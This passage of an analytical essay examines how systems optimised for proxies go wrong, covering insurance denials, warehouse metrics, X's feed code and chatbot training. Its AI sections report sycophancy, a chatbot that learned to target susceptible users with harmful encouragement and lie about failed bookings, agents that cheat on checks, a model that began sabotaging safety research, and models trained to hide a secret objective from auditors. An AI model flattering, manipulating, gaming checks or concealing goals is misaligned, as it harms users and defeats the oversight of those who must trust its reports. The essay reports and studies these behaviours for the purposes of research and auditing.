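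The table is also awkward for Wang and colleagues, because the rule that did best was another case of predictive optimisation. Their presumption still stands, since a developer can rebut it, and a comparison like this one is a good way to start. But a poor proxy does not by itself show that people would decide better. The strongest reason for demanding more of software is probably its reach, because a bad label in a popular product affects every hospital that buys it, while a doctor's bad rule of thumb affects one practice. *AI cannot predict the future* reports that the team has turned its seven criticisms into 27 questions that campaigners can use to challenge a system and developers can use to check their own.

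### Nursing care and the predicted length of stay

In spring 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped paying. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026). His estate now leads a lawsuit against the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, on behalf of people with Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternatives to public Medicare insurance for older Americans.

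The suit concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The true goal, under the insurance contract, is to pay for medically necessary care. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth replaced this goal with the estimate, ignoring patients' own doctors and threatening to dismiss employees who departed from the estimate.

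HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of their projected length. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. Patients who look alike in a database recover at different speeds, so even an excellent estimate of the average will be too short for many of them. If managers hold staff to the estimate, it limits how much care patients receive.

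UnitedHealth told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors, not the program, make all coverage decisions, and that staff use the program to help patients plan their care (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). No court has yet decided who is right.

Patients' families noticed the problem, and the news site STAT exposed the algorithm in November 2023. According to a federal court's summary, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase can't be attributed to the software alone, because UnitedHealthcare began using the contractor and its software at the same time.

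*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives the latest official figures. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12 per cent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those they reviewed on appeal. NaviHealth, which handled half of all requests for the insurers, refused 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed.

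So out of 1,000 requests, insurers refused about 120. About 22 of those patients appealed, and 20 or 21 of them won. The other 98 never appealed. If only half of them would have won, insurers wrongly refused 49 people who never appealed, more than twice the number who won on appeal.

Nobody knows the real proportion, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. According to the lawsuit, patients won 90 per cent of the denials they appealed, and the popular online claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate is wrong for the same reason. The inspector general's figures do not test the algorithm either, because they cover admissions, while the plaintiffs mostly complain that coverage ended too soon, and the report criticises the training and oversight of contractors. Patrick Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' association, objected that the report ignored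 wide variations in the cost and quality of such care. In July 2026 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations nonetheless wrote to UnitedHealthcare to press it on the findings.

Unlike the hospital patients, people whose insurer refuses to pay can appeal, through four levels that end at the Medicare Appeals Council. But an appeal concerns one refusal and doesn't change the estimate or the staff targets. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth issued new denials after patients won appeals, and paid the few claims that neared the final level so that none reached a court. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim ruled that these allegations, if true, made the appeals process futile, and let the patients sue without completing it.

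He also ruled that federal Medicare law blocked five of their seven claims. The two that survived, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend on a sentence in the policy promising that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. The patients can therefore argue that UnitedHealth replaced doctors with software, but they can't win just by showing that the software's estimates were bad. An insurer that used the same program but disclosed it in the policy might have defeated these two claims as well.

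In March 2026 the court's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose the program's development goals, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. The company did not have to hand over the program's data, rules or source code, but these matter less because the dispute is over what managers did with the program's estimate. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) lists the case as ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's coverage ended.

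### Warehouse work by scanner

Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record each item they store, pick or pack. From these records the company calculates indicators of each worker's quality, productivity and inactivity, according to CNIL's *Employee monitoring*, an account by the French data protection authority. Three of the indicators became the subject of a long legal fight:

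- The "stow machine gun" flagged workers who scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while storing them, as a sign of careless handling.
- "Idle time" recorded a scanner that had been inactive for more than ten minutes.
- "Latency time" tracked scanner activity just before and after breaks.

Amazon presumably wants careful, steady work, and its employees want to do that work without exhausting or injuring themselves. Scans are a rough proxy for careful, steady work and don't measure exhaustion or injury. A worker whose scanner is idle may be chatting, but may also be helping a colleague or looking for a missing item.

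After press reports and complaints from employees, CNIL inspected two warehouses in 2019. It fined Amazon €32 million in December 2023, partly because it considered the three indicators excessive. On 23 December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut the fine to €15 million and found all three lawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. The judges reasoned that the first indicator was meant to catch errors and did not force anyone to work at a particular speed, and that a ten-minute pause was long enough to justify recording. They upheld the complaint that Amazon kept every indicator for 31 days without showing why it needed to.

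Data protection law let workers challenge how much information Amazon collected and how long it kept it. The challenge did not address whether a scanner can distinguish good work from bad, and Amazon is still allowed to use the indicators.

Workers' complaints about pace are harder to fit into such a case. In late October 2026, members of the European Parliament visited two Amazon warehouses in Germany and one in Poland, where workers' representatives told them that targets kept rising. Li Andersson, who led the visit, described workers who go faster and are "rewarded with having to work even faster" (The Brussels Times, *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP*, 2026). Amazon's management denied monitoring individual employees. When faster work leads to higher targets, economists call it the ratchet effect. Workers who expect it have a reason to hold back,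 which makes measured output a worse guide to what they can do. Those who don't hold back may be left with a target they can't safely sustain.

There is some evidence of physical harm to workers in the United States. In *Regulating Amazon's Warehouse Algorithms Is About More Than Injuries* (2021), a worker in Los Angeles told The New Republic that she had to scan and sort about 450 boxes an hour, or one every eight seconds, and that people took shortcuts and got hurt. The article also cites a union-backed analysis that found injury rates at Amazon's warehouses were almost 80 per cent higher than in the rest of the industry. A comparison between companies can't establish that quotas caused the difference, but a count of boxes would not reveal the injuries, whatever their cause.

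In September 2026, four pregnant warehouse workers in the United States sued Amazon, alleging that it gives employees "time off task" points for legally protected breaks and can then use the points to dismiss them (Legal 500, *Amazon Pregnancy Discrimination Lawsuit Tests Federal Accommodation Requirements*, 2026). If they are right, the measure treats a lawful break as wasted time. Their challenge is more direct than one over how long Amazon stores the data, because the court can judge the penalty itself against the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act.

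## Do chatbots and AI agents drift in the same way?

A ranking system can only choose among posts people have already written, but a chatbot writes its own answers. If users reward flattery, a chatbot can flatter each of them on demand. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means affirming a user's beliefs or actions when the facts or good judgement are against them.

### How approval becomes a training signal

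A chatbot starts as a base model, a network that has learned to continue text from a vast collection of writing. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common signal is the score r from a reward model, which the developer fits to people's choices between pairs of answers so that

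probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Raters may favour an agreeable answer because they share the user's mistake, can't check the facts, or enjoy being told they are right. The reward model learns this preference along with their better ones.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how training can magnify a slight preference. In their idealised version of the standard method, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × r), where r is the answer's reward and β is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a user believes something false, and raters prefer agreement to correction 55 per cent of the time. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another, the reward for agreement is about 0.2 higher. The table shows how often the model then agrees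 with the false belief.

| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that was unsure | 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| Model that knew better | 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |

A model that rarely agreed at the start has few agreeing answers for training to favour, so knowledge gives some protection.

Training can also increase agreement even when corrections earn more on average. Suppose every correction earns 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, earns 4. With β at 0.1, agreement falls from 30 to 29 per cent. With β at 1, it rises to 50 per cent, because stronger training favours the few charming answers. A developer who checked early would have concluded that training was reducing sycophancy. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration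 they tried.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weight of each signal affects how the model behaves, just as signal weights affect what a feed shows. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had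 been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than sycophancy. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's own rules discouraged it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good results against a few testers' unease, and it launched the model because users had responded well.

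The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just become a reward signal. If training on approval makes a model flattering, testing it with approval ratings will make the flattery look like an improvement.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company could do this quickly because it had an older model to go back to and did not have to retrain the new one.

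OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals or the test results, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that its next major model, GPT-5, was substantially less sycophantic.

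### Are the raters to blame?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested the assumption that people prefer flattery. They graded answers in three datasets in which people had compared answers, distinguishing agreement with sound claims from agreement with bad ones. The preferred answer was usually about as agreeable as the rejected one. In a dataset from paid crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent. In a dataset from five countries, designed to capture diverse values, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent.

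The difference was larger when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. The more agreeable answer was ahead by 23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two answers, but behind by 2.3 points in the five-country collection. The result seems to depend heavily on who rates the answers and what they think they are judging.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. This is a fair description of the data, but a weak preference can still have a large effect, as the table above illustrates. Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users reward the answer they like, is also the dataset most similar to feedback from a thumbs-up button.

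They also found two sources of sycophancy that don't involve human raters. Some developers have a language model grade answers against written criteria. In an experiment on one small model, criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, compared with criteria that played them down. Personalisation had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. This involves no training, so a company could fix its reward signals and still make its product more sycophantic by adding a memory feature.

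Language models show some deference before developers train them to be chatbots. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from base models to finished chatbots, on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already gave more weight to a wrong answer from a professor than to one from an unreliable source. But when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answers. Every version with further training gave in more often than its base model, even on answers it had held firmly. Learning from human text may therefore explain why chatbots defer to experts, while giving in to a displeased user comes mostly from later training.

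### Advice that people like

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common flattery was in 11 models, including GPT-4o. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where readers had decided that the poster had. The models affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases.

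The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. On seven-point scales, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic advice.

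The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people contrite. They also measured intentions after a single exchange, and nobody knows whether those intentions lasted.

Even so, the results show that users' ratings and their wish to return both favour the sycophantic answer, so asking users whether an answer was good would not reveal the fault. A company might learn more by asking them several months later, or by asking the person they had quarrelled with. Social media feeds have this problem to a lesser degree. On Twitter, users' stated preferences partly contradicted the engagement ranking, at least for political posts.

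In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) make a broader version of this argument. Ratings given during or just after a conversation can reflect relief, speed and comfort, but not a gradual loss of skill or of patience with other people. The researchers cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first while their expertise slowly declined. Their paper reviews other people's evidence, and they accept that training on short-term approval is only one possible cause of such harms.

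### Time spent and advertising

When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it did not optimise for time spent. This may well be true of the reward signals, but a company can also optimise through its choice of what to release. In 2025 OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the measures it examines when it tests a model on a small number of users. If a company tests several versions and launches the one that people use most, it is selecting for usage even if nobody trained a model to increase it. OpenAI did not specify which patterns it examines or how much weight it gives them.

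Advertising strengthens the motive, since more conversations give the company more opportunities to show ads. That isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But ruling out "time spent" is a narrow commitment, because a company could ignore the length of conversations and still favour a model that brings people back every day. A promise not to count any measure of usage in favour of a launch would cover both.

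### Learning whom to manipulate

Sycophancy is a fairly mild way to win approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could produce something worse. They started with a small chatbot that had already had safety training, and used language models to play the users in four settings:

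- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed, but users could not see the error.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and if they did, they enjoyed it at first.
- In political chats, users liked to hear agreement.

Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views.

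The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice, which earns more approval than treating all users alike. In a group of 100, encouraging everyone loses the approval of 98 users and encouraging nobody loses the approval of 2, while a chatbot that can tell them apart gets the approval of all 100.

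Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. Even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training material, it barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, though it improved the test scores. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

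The researchers simulated these users and told the chatbot that the susceptible ones were gullible or dependent, although targeting also emerged with less obvious descriptions. The experiment shows that such training can produce targeting, but not that any company's training has done so. It also identifies a danger specific to feedback from users. A model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers, but it may have a lot about a user, particularly if it has access to earlier conversations.

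A follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026), reproduced the targeting in training meant to make chatbots empathetic. It contrasted this with the more usual case, in which the model has no access to the user's traits. In theory, such a model learns to satisfy an average of all its users. Hiding users' traits might therefore prevent targeting, but also lead the model to give some unwarranted validation to people who never wanted it.

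### Models that compete for an audience

Companies can also train models to win sales, votes or clicks from people who never chat with the models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model, playing 20 characters, chose between competing messages, and the researchers trained the two models on the winning messages. In their most quoted result, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

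The underlying rates are less dramatic. The table shows the percentage of messages that a separate model flagged, before and after training with the method that also used the audience's comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
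| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The 188.6 per cent figure is the rise in Qwen's disinformation, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The 7.5 per cent gain means Qwen won 57.5 per cent of its contests against the untrained version. Llama's posts also won more often after training, but they contained less disinformation. Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, a consistent pattern, but mostly by a percentage point or two.

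The idea that a model gains an audience by becoming less honest fits some results better than others. With a simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose by more than half while its sales hardly improved, so the dishonesty may have been a side effect of training rather than a successful sales strategy. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56 per cent of 925 choices. This supports the finding that training made the model more persuasive, but the experiment did not test whether buyers would have felt misled.

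### Agents that cheat

AI agents use software tools to carry out tasks such as repairing a program. Developers often reward them for passing an automatic check, which an agent can satisfy with a shortcut but not with flattery. The American standards agency NIST notes that developers have run into this kind of reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex software tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested for shortcuts that include skipping verification steps, working out an answer from stray information near the task, and tampering with the code that marks the work.

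In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of cheating across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these results:

| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

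Gray Swan wants cheating rates very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If each opportunity carried an independent 0.8 per cent risk, an agent that met 100 of them would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once. Real tasks may offer fewer such opportunities than test scenarios designed to include them, so Gemini's 62.8 per cent rate can't be taken as the share of ordinary jobs on which it cheats.

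The range makes it hard to argue that capable agents inevitably cheat. It is much weaker evidence about training objectives, because the tracker compares finished products whose makers don't publish the rewards they used. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been trained with better-designed checks, or with checks as faulty as the others' plus extra training against cheating. It may also be better at recognising a test. These explanations lead to different predictions about how it would behave on an unfamiliar task, and the score can't distinguish between them.

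To isolate the effect of training, researchers have to follow one model through it. Anthropic did this in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The company gave a model hints about how to exploit its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive users and sabotage safety research, which nobody had trained it to do. This wider misbehaviour fell sharply when the training instructions presented the exploits as allowed. The model was still rewarded for cheating, so the objective alone did not determine what it learned. However, the hints made it easier for the model to discover how to cheat, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often cheating would arise without them.

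Cheating is easier to define than flattery, because an agent's instructions can state which actions are off limits. Britain's AI Security Institute used a language model to search the full record of agents' reasoning and actions for forbidden steps, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. All five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the models were asked about the cheating afterwards, their answers described it as wrong less than half the time, so an operator who wants to know whether an agent cheated needs to check the record of its actions rather than rely on its answer.

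## What does opacity hide, and what does publishing the code reveal?

A company that suspects its agent of cheating can search the record of what the agent did. Outsiders rarely have such a record, and even engineers who have it may not be able to tell why a learned system acted as it did. Researchers call a system opaque when people can't tell what it does or why. People most often propose publishing the source code as a remedy, and X has done this several times. How much it helps depends on why the system is opaque.

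The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguished three causes of opacity. A company or government may keep the system secret, people may lack the training to read it, or it may be too complex for anyone to follow. The third arises because a model that learns from huge amounts of data does not work in steps that a person would recognise. In one of her examples, a network reads handwritten digits. A person explaining how to recognise a 9 would mention a loop and a stroke, but the network does not divide the task that way, so nobody will find that explanation by looking at its parameters.

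In a feed, secrecy mainly hides the proxy and its signal weights. Anyone could understand these if the company disclosed, for example, that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. Secrecy also hides the training data and the results of the company's own experiments.

Published code can still be opaque to people who lack the expertise to understand it. After X released code in January 2026, someone claimed in a post with more than 350,000 views that X would reward people who "raise the vibrations" of the site. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that nobody could possibly draw such conclusions from the release, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Specialists make mistakes too. Another researcher told Engadget that the old system counted actual likes and replies while the new one predicts them, but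 Twitter's 2023 formula also used predictions.

Complexity hides the learned behaviour, even from the company. Thickstun thinks that X's own engineers are increasingly unable to understand decisions about what to show as neural networks take over more of the work.

None of Burrell's headings fully covers the effects on people. A company may be withholding an experiment that shows harm, or it may never have run one. When OpenAI launched an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it had no sycophancy scores to withhold, because none of the tests it required for launch measured sycophancy.

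### What X has published

| Release | Signal weights | Ranking model | Notable omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published | Training code | Trained parameters, user data, most of the code for detecting rule violations |
| January 2026 | Withheld | Design and code | Trained parameters, training data, advertising system |
| May 2026 | Withheld | A small trained version | Parameters of the live model |
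| August 2026 | Published | The training code X itself uses, with synthetic data | Parameters of the live model, systems that predict rule violations, advertising auction |

In 2023 Twitter, as X was then called, adjusted the weights so often that it stored them separately from the code and had to publish them separately too. Narayanan, in his commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, considered them the most important part of the release. The published weights soon went out of date. Engadget reports that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, while a table from April 2023 reproduced by PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media tools, gives the figure as 13.5. Both may be right, because Twitter changed the file soon after publishing it. Musk had pledged to keep the code up to date, but Social Media Today reports that X did not.

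Twitter had a good reason to withhold the trained models and the data behind them, since releasing either would have violated users' privacy, but the models and data matter more than the code. Narayanan explains that models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than models trained on different data with the same algorithm. Meanwhile, Twitter was making data from its official interface prohibitively expensive for researchers. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, asked whether the code release was a distraction from this.

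On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that selects ordinary posts and advertisements on X, and to do so again every four weeks. The code released ten days later was for a new system, in which a network adapted from the language model Grok-1 had replaced most of the hand-built rules. X withheld the signal weights "for security reasons". PPC Land (2026) found nothing in the release about how X ranks advertisements. It did find a note that the code was "representative" of the internal model apart from some changes of scale. Thickstun complained that such a release gives the impression that outsiders could use it for oversight when they can't.

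The next update listed in X's documentation came on 15 May, more than sixteen weeks later. It added code for placing advertisements in the feed and a small trained model that anyone can run. The model has two layers and is useful for learning how the parts fit together, but X does not use its scores to decide what users see.

The August release was far more informative. X published the working weights, the filters that limit a post's visibility and the code it uses to train the live model. According to *What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the repository, X still hasn't published the live model's parameters and has blanked out several severity thresholds by setting them to 9.99. Kumari reports that X also withholds the Grok systems that predict rule violations, so that spammers can't learn to evade them.

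### What a reader of the code can learn

The August code is most useful for finding hand-written rules. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists several. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It lifts some posts by authors with few followers towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. A label reserved for emergencies puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. Clubic's *X avertira désormais quand des gouvernements imposent la limitation de publications* describes another rule, a filter for Brazil's 2026 election. It removes posts by accounts notified to the country's electoral court from the main feed of anyone who doesn't follow them.

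Someone at X chose each of these rules, and a court or journalist can now ask why, or who may apply the emergency label. None of the rules was visible in the feed, where a missing post looks the same whatever removed it.

The weights are harder to interpret than the rules. A copied link has a weight of 20 and a like has a weight of 0.5, hence the claim in Antipov's headline that copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like. But the formula multiplies each weight by the probability of the action. Suppose a user has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.05 per cent chance of copying its link. The like then adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the score and the copied link adds 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01, which is less than half as much. Outsiders know the weights but not the probabilities, so they can't tell which action affects the feed most.

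X has given one clue about the probabilities. It says a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. The possibility of a report therefore subtracts, on average, less than about 47% of what the possibility of a like adds (234 / (0.5 × 1,000) ≈ 0.47), which is far less than the rumour that one report cancels 468 likes would suggest. Comments in the code also cast doubt on the idea that a mob can bury a post by reporting it. A report affects the ranking only if the person came across the post in the home feed, so reports from a group that followed a link from a chat should not have the same effect.

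Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, wanted the release to let members of the public answer three questions themselves: "Am I shadowbanned?", "Why am I seeing this post?" and "Is X fair?" (ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026)).

Shadowbanning means quietly limiting who sees someone's posts, and X has made real progress in disclosing it. Its new tool, Under the Hood, lets users download a report on the labels that may have reduced their visibility over the past month. At launch the report gave only monthly totals, but since September it has also named the country behind any legal demand to withhold a post. Users can therefore find out that X labelled them, but often not why, because X has not published the systems that predict violations. The tool also doesn't help users whose posts carry no label but score badly.

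The code shows in general terms that a user sees a post because the model predicted the user would interact with it. To explain one particular post, an investigator would need the live parameters and the user's history.

To assess fairness, a reader can check the published code for an instruction to favour one party, and it would be useful to know if there is none. But the live model may have learned a preference that isn't written in the code.

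All of this assumes that X runs the code it published. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised on 15 July to invite outside reviewers to check this. X let outside researchers train and run its scoring system before the August release, but that establishes only that the published code works. The October announcement of new models for predicting viewing time added to the uncertainty. X did not disclose how much influence the models have, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that it also did not disclose whether all users had them yet.

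### Does X's feed favour one side?

Researchers who want to know whether the feed leans politically have to study what it shows people. They can do this in several ways, and what they can prove depends on the method.

Researchers can study an opaque feed from outside by creating test accounts whose history they control completely. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara ran 120 such accounts on X for six weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Accounts set up to lean left or right saw more from their own side. New accounts, about which the system had almost no information, saw a feed that leaned right. But scripted accounts imitate people only crudely, and the default feed might have leaned right only because right-leaning posts were the most popular on X at the time.

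Epstein and colleagues studied values on X using data donated by real people, whose browser extension recorded both the ranked feed and the posts from accounts they followed. The ranked feed amplified posts that clashed with users' own values, and did so more for Democrats than for others. The team suggested that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may engage more with posts they disagree with. Epstein suspects that the system learns a lot from replies, which made up less than 7 per cent of interactions. Recordings like these can show what people saw, but researchers can't easily use them to separate the model's contribution from the users' own habits.

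Researchers need to assign feeds at random to learn whether a feed changes people's opinions or merely reflects them. When Gauthier and colleagues did so in 2023, people who switched to X's algorithmic feed became more conservative in their views on current events. That is the best evidence that the feed changes opinions. But the team could only switch the whole algorithm on or off, so it couldn't identify which part was responsible.

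In 2023, readers of Twitter's code discovered that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between 2 and 4. Narayanan explains that this multiplier doesn't give the increase in reach, which depends on how users respond to a post and how the system responds to them in turn. Subscribers' reach could have changed by a factor lower than 2 or higher than 4. Only Twitter could know the factor, and only if it had run an experiment that varied this setting alone.

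The test accounts and the randomised experiment both suggest that the feed leaned right, but neither can show whether anyone intended this. Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI argues that the lean could have arisen without intent. In his view, populist and right-wing posts attract a disproportionate share of likes, replies and reposts, because emotional and insulting content quickly provokes both agreement and outrage. A model trained to find posts that get such reactions will learn to promote these posts. His account is plausible but has not been tested on the live model.

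### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Investigators with access to a trained network can also examine its internal workings. Nobody outside X can do this with the live ranking model, but researchers have tried it on language models, which are closely related to X's model.

The best-known attempt is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They gave a model the secret goal of pleasing reward models by exploiting their flaws, and challenged other researchers to find it. The team invented 52 such flaws, including rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and trained the model on made-up documents describing them. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of the flaws and left the rest out of this stage of training. The model also exploited the flaws that had appeared only in the documents. It had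 apparently learned the general goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly, rather than a list of separate habits. Finally, the team trained the model not to reveal any of this.

Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three could examine its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find it.

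The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into components that often correspond to recognisable ideas. If a component was active when the model exploited a flaw, investigators could use it to find the documents from which the model had learned about that flaw.

This is encouraging, but the game was easier than real life. Its training data contained documents that described the flaws in plain English, whereas a feed's training data consist of clicks and viewing times, so no search will find a description of what the model has learned to promote. The teams also knew that there was something to find.

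*AuditBench* (2026), a successor that covers far more cases, complicates the natural conclusion from this result, that auditors need to see inside the model. It consists of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, such as deferring to users or opposing the regulation of AI. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated them, using different tools in different runs. Tools for inspecting a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only query the model from outside, especially those that use other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence when researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent reach the right answer.

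The two results can be reconciled. The team that failed in 2025 lacked both the training data and the parameters, and the lack of data may be why it failed. The 2026 investigator was a machine, and people might make better use of the internal evidence. Either way, an auditor who can ask a model thousands of varied questions may achieve a good deal even if the company withholds the parameters.

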